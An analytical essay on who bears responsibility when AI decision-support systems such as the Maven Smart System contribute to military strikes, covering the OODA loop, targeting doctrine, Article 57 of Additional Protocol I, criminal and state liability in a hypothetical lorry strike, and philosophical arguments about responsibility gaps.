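# Human responsibility in AI-enabled military command, from sensing to action

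## The command loop, AI decision support and the meanings of responsibility

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) in command to identify objects in imagery, combine intelligence from many sources, rank targets and propose courses of action. Most such software consists of AI decision-support systems, which analyse data and offer information or recommendations that a human may accept or reject. Official policy generally holds that humans remain responsible for what follows. Applying that principle to a particular strike takes work because the strike may rest on contributions from a sensor operator, several analysts, a lawyer, a commander, a pilot and the engineers who trained the model, none of whom saw the whole process.

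The main American example is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir supplies to the Department of Defense. Every combatant command (the headquarters that direct US operations by region or function) uses it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September.

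### Boyd's loop and its critics

John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described combat decisions as a repeating cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, the "OODA loop". In command terms, these phases are sensing, orientation, decision and action, which together form the command loop. Boyd first had fighter pilots in mind. The pilot who completes the cycle faster than the opponent gains the advantage.

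Boyd himself extended the loop from air combat to command. Boyd's *Organic Design for Command and Control* (2026), a posthumous edition of a briefing whose last known printed version dates from May 1987, equates the loop with the process of command and control and treats orientation as its central part. Orientation is the set of images and impressions of the world that people form from their heritage, culture, past experience and present circumstances. Boyd held that it "shapes the way we observe, the way we decide, the way we act". An officer who expects an armoured attack looks for tanks, reads ambiguous vehicles as tanks and chooses among responses to tanks. An error in orientation therefore affects both the decision and what people look for next.

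Boyd objected to the military's habit of responding to failures, such as the 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran, by buying more sensors, computers, displays and fusion centres. He wanted shared experience and trust between commanders and subordinates instead. He took one of his examples, the Israeli general Yeshayahu Gavish in the war of June 1967, from the historian Martin van Creveld. Gavish received the usual reports but also listened to the radio networks of subordinate units, and he once corrected an "entirely false" impression of the battle that was forming at a brigadier's headquarters. He could do so because the radio networks gave him information that had not passed through official reporting.

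According to Polk's *A Critique of the Boyd Theory*, most of the US services adopted only the four steps of Boyd's loop, as a convenient description of command and control, while the Marine Corps accepted more of the theory. Much of the criticism has been directed at this four-step version. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) reviews complaints that the loop is too simple, too abstract, hard to falsify and too focused on speed. Boyd's defenders reply that he offered an analogy rather than a tested model, and that his final version, from 1995, had feedback between all the phases.

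A more damaging objection for anyone assigning responsibility concerns scale. The loop fits one pilot against another, but a headquarters contains many people, each in their own loop and moving at their own pace. Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, argues that the model becomes less useful as these dependent loops multiply. An analyst's action, such as entering a label in a database, becomes part of an intelligence officer's sensing. That officer's decision to nominate a target reaches the commander as information, and the commander's order starts a pilot's loop. Context can be lost at every handover, as when the label is passed on without the blurred image it was based on. Daniels also warns that haste can magnify the effects of bad observation and orientation. The four phases still help to locate an AI output and the people around it, but they are a poor guide to who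 had authority over whom.

### The loop beside the joint targeting cycle

One has to look at procedure to see where authority lies. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides US targeting into six phases, which together form the joint targeting cycle. The Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) lists the same six. They correspond roughly to the command loop as follows.

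| Command loop | Closest phases of the joint targeting cycle | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | None of its own; parts of phase 5 and phase 6 (combat assessment) | Collecting imagery and signals, locating objects, inspecting damage |
| Orientation | Phase 1 (commander's objectives, guidance and intent); phase 2 (target development and prioritisation) | Working out what an object is, what it does for the enemy and whether forces may attack it |
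| Decision | Phase 3 (capabilities analysis); phase 4 (commander's decision and force assignment) | Comparing weapons and effects, assigning forces |
| Action | Phase 5 (mission planning and force execution) | Detailed unit planning, the attack itself |

The fit is poor in several places. The cycle opens with a decision, since the commander's objectives determine what counts as a target before most of the sensing begins. Intelligence collection supports all six phases. Decisions are also spread across the phases. In phase 2, staff vet and validate a target and put it on a list before anyone assigns a weapon to it, and the commander may delegate both the validation and the approval of the prioritised list. An officer who "takes the decision" in phase 4 may be choosing among targets that other people have already declared lawful and worthwhile.

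Timing causes the largest mismatch. In deliberate targeting, planners work from targets they already know about. Regional commands keep a database entry and an electronic folder on each one, which together form its target record and state what the target is and why forces may attack it. Orientation may therefore end long before the attack, and the strike may rest on outdated information unless somebody has kept the record up to date. Dynamic targeting deals with targets of opportunity, usually within the current 24 hours, through six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. These steps form a complete command loop inside phase 5. The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the same general standards to both kinds of targeting but accept that staff may know a dynamic target in less detail before the strike.

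### What Maven produces at each phase

Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to use software to review drone footage that analysts had no time to watch. It grew into the Maven Smart System, a platform that is now used in all four phases.

In sensing, AI decision support produces a detection, which amounts to a claim that an object of a certain type is at a certain place. Maven Smart System's computer-vision models find possible targets in live satellite or drone video and mark them with a yellow box on the user's screen, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Human analysts remain responsible for validating each detection. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes a demonstration in which Cameron Stanley,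 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed how a user moves a detection into a workflow with a few clicks.

For orientation, the system combines data into one map that replaces eight or nine separate systems. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Large language models, which are trained on very broad collections of text, help interpret the data. A former technical chief of Maven said that they can help analysts read an adversary's intent and search thousands of detections for patterns over time. Boyd cared about this phase most. It is also where a user has the least chance of checking the product by eye, because nobody can recheck 179 sources in a few hours the way they can recheck a yellow box.

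At the decision stage, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could carry out a given strike, and the user compares them on time to strike, distance and fuel. Ranking assets for a chosen target is a different function from nominating the target. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) treat intelligence processing and target nomination as separate uses of decision support with separate problems, and object to arguments about "military AI" that do not distinguish between such uses. Public demonstrations of Maven show it ranking strike assets. Other systems reportedly nominate people whose pattern of life resembles that of existing suspects, and an error in that nomination puts the wrong person on the target list.

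The output of the action phase is tasking. The user orders the strike in Maven and then watches its effects through the same feeds. Maven sent fire orders to a rocket launcher in a 2020 test, and by 2023 it was generating fire missions through the Army's artillery software in real operations, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*.

The gain in speed is large. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. The comparison covers efficiency but not accuracy, and the smaller cell has far fewer people to share the checking. Stanley credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, an average of about 340 a day. Many cells work in parallel, however, and the figure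 does not show how long anyone looked at a given target.

Responsibility for the software has also moved. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency produced the computer-vision models until a March 2026 memo ordered the transfer of Maven's administration and oversight to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office has since become the SIO on President Trump's orders, and that experts have pressed it to publish as much as its predecessor did. Anyone tracing a faulty detection would first have to find out which office was in charge of the model at the time.

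### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, distinguish it from decision support in two ways. The weapon operates only during the execution of a mission, whereas decision support can be used at every stage of targeting. The weapon also carries out a general decision that humans made in advance, while the user of a support system makes a specific decision about a particular target. An advance decision on the conditions under which a system will act is a pre-authorisation. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by a support system does harm only if a person believes it and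 acts on it.

A weapon system's category depends on its settings as much as on its hardware. The American Patriot air-defence missile system, for example, changes category when it is switched from manual mode, in which the operator engages the target that the system has selected, to "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the target independently.

People usually describe the human in these arrangements as in, on or out of the loop. A human is in the loop when the system cannot attack until that person approves the engagement, on the loop when the system acts by itself but a person supervises it and can stop it, and out of the loop when nobody can intervene after activation. The operator is in the loop in Patriot's manual mode and on the loop in supervised auto-fire. With a landmine, which some people class as an autonomous weapon, everyone is out of the loop. The loop in these phrases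 covers only the last part of Boyd's loop, from a selected target to the use of force, so an officer can be "in the loop" without having had any part in the sensing and orientation that produced the target.

Approval alone is weak evidence that a human made the decision. Suppose an operator sees the words "missile launcher", a confidence score and an "accept" button, but has no time to open the video. The system counts as decision support, but the software's classification determines what the missile hits, much as it would in auto-fire. Blanchard and Bruun call the human in this position a "passive approver". Requiring approval still leaves a chance of catching a gross error and links a named person to the strike. But it does not make the system safer than an autonomous weapon unless the operator can tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

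Johnson expects the line between machine analysis and human judgement to blur further as forces come to depend on AI. Agentic systems add to this blurring because they pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own sources and tools. By the time a human reads the recommendation, the software has also selected the evidence. Palantir has already shown an agent that takes in drone detections through Maven and recommends next steps.

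### Four meanings of responsibility

In a hypothetical case, an AI system labels a lorry at a crossroads as a mobile missile launcher. An analyst has orders to compare every such label with a second source but, with forty labels waiting, skips the check on this one. The commander approves the strike. The lorry was carrying water, and the strike kills the two people in it.

*Task responsibility* is a duty to do or check something, assigned in advance to a named post. The analyst failed in such a duty, and would have failed even if the lorry had turned out to be a launcher. US doctrine assigns many such duties. The Joint Chiefs of Staff task the intelligence directorate with prioritising collection, analysis and validation, the operations directorate with coordinating operations, and the staff judge advocate, the commander's lawyer, with advising on the law of war and the rules of engagement.

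*Moral responsibility* concerns who deserves blame, which depends on what people knew, what they could have found out and what they could control. The analyst deserves some blame. If a superior had set a pace at which nobody could make the comparison, the superior deserves much of that blame instead. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a harm occurs and no person meets the conditions for being held responsible.

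*Individual liability* means a person is legally answerable for a breach. To convict, a criminal court would need an offence and the state of mind it requires, and an honest mistake about a lorry may involve neither. Command responsibility, a superior's criminal liability for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes, would not apply to the commander here unless a subordinate had committed a crime.

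*State responsibility* means that a state answers for the conduct of its armed forces. If the strike broke the law of armed conflict, the state owes reparation even if no court convicts anyone.

The four meanings of responsibility can therefore give four different answers about the same two deaths. The claim that "a human remains responsible" may be true of the state but not of anyone in the room, or true only of the analyst's task.

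### Override and the two ways of misjudging advice

To override is to reject, change or stop an AI recommendation or an action that follows from it. In the lorry case, the analyst could have corrected the label, the commander could have refused the strike and the pilot could have broken off the attack, but each had less time to act than the person before.

People can make two opposite errors when using automated advice. Automation bias is relying on the advice more than its accuracy warrants. For example, a commander sees what looks like a water tank in the video but approves the strike because the label reads "launcher". Algorithm aversion is rejecting automated advice even when it is right or more reliable than the alternative. For example, after three false alarms in a morning, an analyst dismisses a fourth label that is correct, and the launcher fires.

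A simple count of overrides does not show how often an analyst accepts wrong labels or rejects correct ones. Suppose that 95 of every 100 labels are correct. An analyst who accepts them all makes 5 mistakes. An analyst who rejects 20 at random will, on average, reject 19 correct labels and accept 4 wrong ones, for a total of 23 mistakes. Rejecting more labels improves accuracy only if the analyst can tell which ones are likely to be wrong, and that requires information the system did not supply. Some mistakes also do more harm than others. A commander may reasonably tell a cell to reject doubtful labels more often than accuracy alone would justify, and accept missing some launchers in order to kill fewer civilians.

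## Who can be held legally liable, and for what kind of fault

Legal liability for a mistaken strike begins with a duty that somebody failed to perform. The main one comes from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. Under the rule of proportionality, they must also refrain from an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States and Israel have not ratified the Protocol, but Wolf (2025) notes in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* that the duty to verify is probably also customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

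Article 57 also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military. This clause does not specify who must stop the attack, so it can bind a pilot or weapons operator who had no part in planning the strike.

### Verification when software does part of the checking

States generally understand "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible, in light of humanitarian and military considerations. Wolf interprets this to mean that a precaution is feasible if its benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage it causes. Suppose analysts spend five minutes on each AI label instead of one. They catch more errors, but the same staff check only a fifth as many labels, and some real launchers may get away. A state may weigh that disadvantage when it decides how much checking to do. It could not weigh military disadvantage when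 deciding whether to follow an absolute rule, such as the ban on intentionally attacking civilian objects.

A headquarters could abuse this reasoning by buying software to raise its strike rate and then pleading that it had no time to check the results. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) rejects that plea because a party that deliberately shortens the time for verification cannot use the shortage as an excuse. This is compatible with Wolf's weighing of costs if pressure created by an enemy, such as a launcher seconds from firing, is treated differently from pressure a headquarters chooses to put on itself, such as a daily strike quota. Many cases fall between the two, because a commander who slows down may lose a real advantage, and nobody has settled how much of that advantage the commander must give up.

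Wolf argues that the duty to verify targets begins well before an operator accepts or rejects a recommendation, the stage that most writing on verification covers. The duty applies to decisions about which class of object forces may attack, whether to classify objects with software rather than with analysts alone, and which features mark an object as a member of the class. It also applies to the classification itself and, if the target's whereabouts are unknown, to identifying and locating it. An error at any of these stages can kill a civilian. If the chosen feature for a launcher is "long vehicle with a cylinder on top", the system will pick out water tankers however well it works. Wolf extends the duty to every stage because care at one is worthless if forces are careless at the next. For example, NATO struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because staff mistook it for a different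 building, and care in deciding which buildings were lawful targets could not have prevented that.

This argument is persuasive about the purpose of Article 57, but less so about its wording. An officer who sets the confidence threshold for a campaign plausibly "plans" its attacks, but the word hardly covers an engineer who chose the training images three years earlier.

Villar, in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, doubts that an operator's approval amounts to verification. Software that only displays information leaves the legal assessment to the person reading it, but software that generates a target profile has already selected the data points, and the operator no longer sees the context that gives them meaning. Israel has answered such criticism by saying that staff in the wider targeting process verify targets as they would without AI. Which side is right in a given case depends on where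 the later checks get their information. If the second analyst works from the same database entry that the software filled in, the target has in effect been checked only once.

### What a reasonable commander can know

Courts judge a commander's decision by what the commander could know at the time. Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, trace this principle to the Nuremberg case of the German general Lothar Rendulic. The tribunal held that the destruction he ordered was not criminal, because he had acted on his judgement and the information he had. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set a more demanding test in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general who commanded the siege of Sarajevo. It asked whether a well-informed person in the attacker's position, using the available information sensibly, could have foreseen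 excessive civilian casualties. If so, the attack was disproportionate, which means that even an honest commander can fail the test by using the information badly.

The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* says the law of armed conflict presumes that humans remain sufficiently aware of what their systems produce. Drawing on Israel's reported use of decision-support systems since October 2023, Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that AI now takes part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and that cognitive bias, system error and speed distort human oversight. They therefore challenge the related belief that these systems merely assist a human who decides as before. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, adds that people tend to treat the software's errors as non-critical because they presume that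 a human will correct them.

If that presumption fails, the reasonable commander standard has a problem, because it starts from the available information. A commander who sees a "launcher" label but not the blurred image behind it may be acting reasonably on that information in approving the strike, even though no competent officer would have accepted the label after seeing the image.

Access to more data can also increase a commander's exposure to liability. A Maven user may be able to access well over a hundred data sources, so the "available information" now includes much that nobody opened. A prosecutor could argue that a reasonable commander would have asked for the video, or for the model's error rate on that type of vehicle. Trabucco and Larsen come close to this position. They hold that a commander with reasonable grounds to doubt a system must stop using it, even if higher authority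 has ordered its use, and they recommend that Danish commanders receive information about a system's training, testing and risks. Without such a rule, a headquarters could protect its commanders by never asking for error rates.

Proportionality raises a separate problem, because software gives more weight to things that can be counted. Dorsey's example is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a preset number of expected civilian deaths that armed forces use to assess strikes. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) quotes the former Pentagon lawyer Sarah Harrison, who explains that no such number can settle the legal question because fifteen civilian deaths might be proportionate in one attack and plainly excessive in another. A commander who approves a strike only because the estimate was below the limit has not made the assessment that Article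 57 requires.

### Four standards of fault

Criminal liability for a breach of Article 57 depends on the person's state of mind and on which body of law applies. The *Rome Statute*, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, contains the rules on intent and command responsibility. The US military code punishes mere neglect. A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty.

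| Form of liability | Fault required | What else must be true |
|---|---|---|
| War crime (Article 30) | Intent and knowledge | The act meets the definition of a crime, such as intentionally attacking civilians |
| Command responsibility (Article 28) | The superior knew or should have known | Forces under the superior's control committed a crime, and the superior failed to take reasonable measures |
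| Dereliction of duty (Article 92 of the US military code) | Neglect is enough | The accused is subject to military law and had a duty to perform |
| State responsibility | No individual fault, unless the rule itself requires it | The state's forces broke a rule of international law |

Article 30 of the Rome Statute leaves little room for liability based on carelessness. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Someone who honestly mistakes a water lorry for a launcher does not intend to attack civilians in either sense. Scharf and Bazzy ask whether reliance on faulty AI intelligence is a reasonable mistake of fact, but the text of Article 32 does not require the mistake to be reasonable. A mistake of fact is an excuse if it negates the required mental element. In Galić, the Yugoslavia tribunal went further than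 Article 30 appears to, reading "wilfully" in Protocol I as covering recklessness but not negligence.

Error rates make Article 30 harder to apply. Suppose 10% of a system's nominations are wrong, the errors are independent and no later check removes them. A commander who approves one nomination takes a 10% risk of hitting the wrong target, but one who approves 100 can be practically certain of hitting at least one wrong target, since the chance that all 100 are right is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 38,000. A prosecutor might argue that this second commander knew wrongful deaths would occur in the ordinary course of events. The defence would reply that the commander believed each target was lawful, and that courts try particular attacks. The wording of Article 30 does not settle which argument is right.

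For command responsibility, the *Rome Statute* requires that the superior "should have known" of the crimes, which Scharf and Bazzy take to include a duty to seek out reasonably available information. Article 86 of Protocol I is narrower on this point, since the superior must already have had information pointing to the breach. But it covers any breach of the Protocol by a subordinate, criminal or not, and allows for disciplinary as well as criminal responsibility. Article 87 adds that states must require commanders to make their forces aware of the rules, prevent breaches and, where appropriate, take action against those responsible.

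Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the US military code, attaches legal liability to task responsibility by punishing service members who are derelict in a duty they knew of or reasonably should have known of. The duty can come from a treaty, a regulation, an order or a standard operating procedure. Neglect means failing to take the care that a reasonably prudent person would have taken, but a person who fails through sheer ineptitude is not guilty. The maximum sentence for neglect is three months' confinement, or eighteen months if the neglect results in death or grievous injury.

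States can be held responsible as well as individuals. Under Article 25 of the *Rome Statute*, the rules on individual responsibility do not affect state responsibility, and Protocol I makes a state responsible for all acts of the members of its armed forces.

### The lorry case with a supplier added

This section adds some facts to the earlier example of the water lorry that software labelled a missile launcher. The supplier's tests had shown that its latest model mistook one water tanker in twelve for a launcher, but the supplier recorded this figure in an annex that never reached the headquarters. The commander had told the cell to clear forty labels an hour and knew that the software had produced two false launcher labels the week before. As before, the analyst skipped the check against a second source, which orders required. All of them believed they were helping to destroy a launcher.

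*The analyst* committed no war crime, because the intent required by Article 30 was missing. Command responsibility does not apply, because the analyst had no subordinates. Article 92 does apply, since the order created a duty and the analyst neglected it. The best defence is the pace of the work. Forty labels an hour leaves ninety seconds for each, so if a proper comparison takes four minutes, the analyst could not have obeyed both orders. A court-martial might acquit on that ground or only reduce the sentence. The analyst is still the easiest person to charge, despite having the least control over the process, because the duty was specific and the failure to perform it is simple to prove.

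*The commander* also lacked intent. Two false labels show a risk, but they are far from enough to establish knowledge that this strike would kill civilians, and they would be thin evidence even of recklessness. Article 28 does not apply because the analyst committed no crime for which the commander could be held responsible. Article 86 comes closer because skipping verification may breach the Protocol, but the commander had information only about software errors, not about analysts skipping checks. The remaining charge is dereliction, for which a prosecutor would argue that a prudent officer would have slowed the cell down after the second false label. If the commander had merely passed on a pace set by a higher headquarters, the prosecutor would have to make the same argument against someone there who had never heard of the two errors.

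*The supplier* escapes every form of liability in the table. The International Criminal Court tries only natural persons, so it cannot try a company. Its rule on aiding and abetting covers only people who act with the purpose of facilitating a crime, and the engineers did not intend one. The US military code does not normally apply to a civilian engineer working at home. Civil claims are also difficult, at least in the United States. After an American warship shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a federal appeals court dismissed a suit against both the government and the makers of the ship's air-defence system (*Koohi v. United States*, 1992). The government might have a contract claim over the buried test result, but that would not compensate the families of the two dead.

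*The state* cannot shift the blame to the supplier, because its own forces chose to rely on the software and carried out the attack. If the second-source check was feasible, the state broke Article 57 by not making it, whichever person was at fault. The army's own order to make the check is good evidence that it was feasible. If the analyst had made the check and the second source had also shown a launcher, the forces might have done everything feasible. The state would then have broken no rule, although the same two people would be dead. Article 57 requires careful conduct rather than a correct result, so even state responsibility can leave the families without a claim. If there was a breach, they may still struggle to find a court that can hear them.

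### Legal review before a system enters service

The tanker error could have been discovered long before the strike. Article 36 of Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers disagree about whether this requirement covers decision-support software.

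Trabucco and Larsen set out the case for including it using four criteria proposed by the legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska. A system should undergo review if it could affect a state's compliance with the law of armed conflict, is integral to military decisions, provides actionable intelligence and has an intended use that contributes directly or indirectly to harm on the battlefield. Under the third criterion, a program that puts reports on a map presents information, whereas one that marks a vehicle as a launcher and tracks it gives a commander something to act on.

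Trabucco and Larsen reply that Klonowska overlooks procurement. They argue that armed forces already test and validate new systems extensively before buying them, and that this process could address many of her concerns. They concede that a system which avoids Article 36 review may receive less scrutiny of its compliance with the law of armed conflict, and they suggest adding a tailored legal review to procurement. Such a review can catch problems that a technical test misses. For example, a classifier can meet a contract's requirement of 95% accuracy even if most of the objects it misclassifies are water tankers and ambulances. A procurement officer may pass that system, but a lawyer ought to ask what it will do in a town that depends on water deliveries. Human Rights Watch warns that formal methods and simulations can assess AI systems only partially, and a review of one version may not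 hold after retraining.

Scharf and Bazzy hold that the Israeli targeting systems known as Gospel and Lavender require legal review, but note that Article 36 does not bind Israel, which has not ratified the Protocol. A state that is bound and skips the review breaches the treaty, but no official commits a war crime by skipping it. A review matters to individual liability mainly as evidence. If a lawyer had written that the model confused tankers with launchers and the headquarters had received the document, the commander could hardly have claimed not to know.

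### Whether existing law is enough

There is a reasonable case that the law has no gap. Trabucco and Larsen observe that technology has long been part of targeting decisions, and that with decision-support systems a commander still authorises the attack and human lawyers still review it. Before AI, an analyst who misread a photograph would have escaped liability under Article 30 for the same reason as the analyst in the lorry case. Leaving negligence to military discipline also has a practical justification, because officers who faced a war crimes trial for every careless error might hold back from lawful attacks or stop writing down their doubts.

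Scharf and Bazzy, by contrast, see an "accountability chasm". AI spreads a mistake across many people, each of whom may be only slightly careless, and its speed multiplies the mistakes. They want courts to address this without new treaties, by treating AI systems as "digital subordinates" that commanders must train, monitor and restrain. They would also count developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders, so the "should have known" standard could reach the supplier's manager who saw the tanker figure.

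Their proposal conflicts with the wording of the law it relies on. Command responsibility applies to crimes by subordinates, and software cannot commit a crime because, as Scharf and Bazzy accept, it has no intent. Courts would have to recognise a crime without a guilty mind or drop the requirement of an underlying crime. Judges at the International Criminal Court have little freedom to do either, since its statute forbids them to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. The manager also lacks the "effective command and control" over military users that Article 28 requires. Scharf and Bazzy also suggest accessory liability for people who knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely. This is closer to existing law, but it would cover none of the three parties in the lorry case unless a court treated awareness of some errors as knowledge of the danger.

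Strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, would avoid these difficulties. Scharf and Bazzy discuss a version by Paul Williams and Ryan Westlake, under which participating in an AI-assisted military system would be enough for criminal responsibility, whatever the individual's intent. They reject it because international criminal law has traditionally treated moral fault as essential to serious crimes. Their objection is strong. The analyst would also have one less reason to make the check if the rule convicted them of a war crime either way.

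The gap is therefore real, but "chasm" overstates it. Careless error in the lorry case can lead to a court-martial and a claim against the state, but not to a war crimes conviction or, probably, to any penalty for the supplier. How serious the gap is depends on enforcement, and legal texts are poor evidence of that. Rendulic and Galić concerned human judgement without software, so they are only a rough guide to how a court would treat a confidence score. Dereliction charges under Article 92 depend on commanders, who may prefer a reprimand or retraining, especially if a trial would expose the pace they had set. If every analyst in the cell had been skipping the second source for months, one court-martial might convict the analyst on duty that day, while another might conclude that the unit had abandoned the check with its commander's consent.

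## Whether AI advice can leave a harm with no one morally responsible

Even if a court-martial acquits the analyst in the lorry case, the analyst or someone else may still deserve blame for the two deaths. Philosophers usually hold a person morally responsible only if the person could choose freely between real alternatives (the control condition) and knew the relevant facts or could have found them out (the knowledge condition). These conditions overlap with the legal standards of fault, but people can deserve blame for conduct that no court would punish.

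A commander who approves an AI recommendation has little control over the strike if they approve passively, with no time to look at the evidence, or if they must write a justification for every refusal but not for an approval. They seem to meet the control condition only because the strike does not happen without their approval.

The knowledge condition is harder to meet. The commander needs to know what the object is, how often the software misjudges such objects, and whether the staff made the checks they were ordered to make. In the lorry case, the commander was wrong about the object, had only a hint of the error rate, and assumed the checks had been made. That ignorance excuses the commander only if the commander was not to blame for it.

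### The responsibility-gap argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines which learn can break the link between harm and blame. His argument runs as follows.

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, and control includes being able to predict its behaviour.
2. Ordinary machines meet this requirement. The operator knows from the manual what the machine will do and answers for the results. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer answers.
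3. A learning machine changes its own rules during use. Nobody can read what a neural network has learned by inspecting it, and a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors.
4. Makers and operators therefore cannot predict or control some of its actions, and it would be unjust to blame them for those.
5. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

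Some harms will therefore occur that nobody can fairly be blamed for. One of Matthias's examples is a Mars rover that learns to judge terrain from its own video images and then drives into a hole. The operator didn't command it to go there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the rover acted on images it collected after landing.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument from the ethics of war. He holds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. He argues that the programmers are not to blame if they disclosed the risk, because the buyers accepted it. A system that can choose differently from what its programmers intended has also left their control, as grown children leave their parents'. A commander can fairly be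 blamed when artillery shells land off target, but not when a weapon really chooses its own targets. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong because no one can be held responsible, whereas Matthias expects people to keep using the machines and wants morality and law to adapt.

The two arguments depend on different degrees of autonomy. Sparrow's is about an aircraft that acts for reasons of its own, and he accepts that existing weapons are still comparable to artillery. Matthias's requires only unpredictability, which more systems have but which is a weaker excuse. He dismisses error statistics because, as he correctly says, they can't rule out a particular error. But an officer who knowingly uses a classifier that mistakes one tanker in twelve for a launcher has chosen to impose that risk on tanker drivers, and can deserve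 blame for that choice without knowing which driver would die.

### Whether the argument carries over to approved advice

Sparrow concedes that human approval avoids his dilemma in the short to medium term, but adds that a version of it returns whenever the human relies crucially on an AI system's work. His example is a fighter pilot whose display turns radar data into icons for friend and foe. If an icon is wrong and the pilot shoots down the aircraft it represents, it is unclear whether the pilot is responsible.

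Matthias is more doubtful about approval. He discusses a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available, and says that if an expert could check every output, nobody would need the machine. This goes too far, because checking often takes less time than searching. An analyst may need a day to find one launcher in a thousand images but only a few minutes to confirm it once software has marked the spot. His point applies better to orientation, where a proper check would mean repeating most of the work.

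People can also be careless in deciding whether to act on advice. Zeiser (2024) points out in *Owning Decisions* that someone who negligently relies on an opaque system may deserve blame for doing so even if they cannot explain the resulting decision. There is a responsibility gap only if everyone took proper care. In the version of the lorry case where the second source also shows a launcher, nobody is to blame if the supplier disclosed the tanker figure and the commander watched the video without rushing.

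AI may not have created that gap. Matthias himself describes a technician who steers a rover by remote control and loses it in a sandstorm, and there society bears the loss. Sparrow also allows for accidents, but objects to weapons that *typically* leave nobody responsible. Software does change whose judgement an investigator can examine. When a human analyst misreads a photograph, a superior can ask how carefully the analyst looked. A classifier cannot have been careless, so the investigator has to question the people who tested it, bought it and set its threshold. If they kept no records, nobody can tell whether the error was an honest accident or the result of negligence.

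Part of the dispute arises because people mean different things by "responsibility". *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (2024) notes that Sparrow means deserved punishment, while others mean an obligation to explain and justify what happened. Zeiser separates accountability (who deserves blame), answerability (who can justify the decision) and attributability (whose values the decision expresses), and he thinks decision support mainly threatens attributability. For instance, a lower confidence threshold finds more launchers but also mislabels more lorries as launchers, so whoever sets it decides how many mislabelled lorries to accept for each launcher found. A commander who is never told of that choice approves strikes that partly express someone else's values. Zeiser suggests showing users such values so that they can endorse them, or letting users adjust them. Restricting software to describing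 objects does not fully solve the problem, because the label "launcher" already depends on the threshold.

### Many hands and the nearest human

In practice an investigator is more likely to find too many people who might be responsible than to find none. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on public officials, where so many people contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. In the lorry case, the analyst, the commander, the supplier and whoever failed to pass the annex on can each point out that the deaths also required the others' failures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* says that complex systems make it harder to give the account people expect when something goes wrong.

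The involvement of many people in a harm does not create a responsibility gap, however, because there is plenty of fault among them. Sharing blame also does not have to reduce each person's blame. Two people who each neglect a duty may each deserve full blame for the neglect, even if neither could have killed anyone alone.

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator is held morally and legally responsible for a failure despite having had little control over it, while the technology keeps its reputation.

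Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator. The operators relied on other, misleading readings, thought there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident, but the press blamed human error in early headlines.

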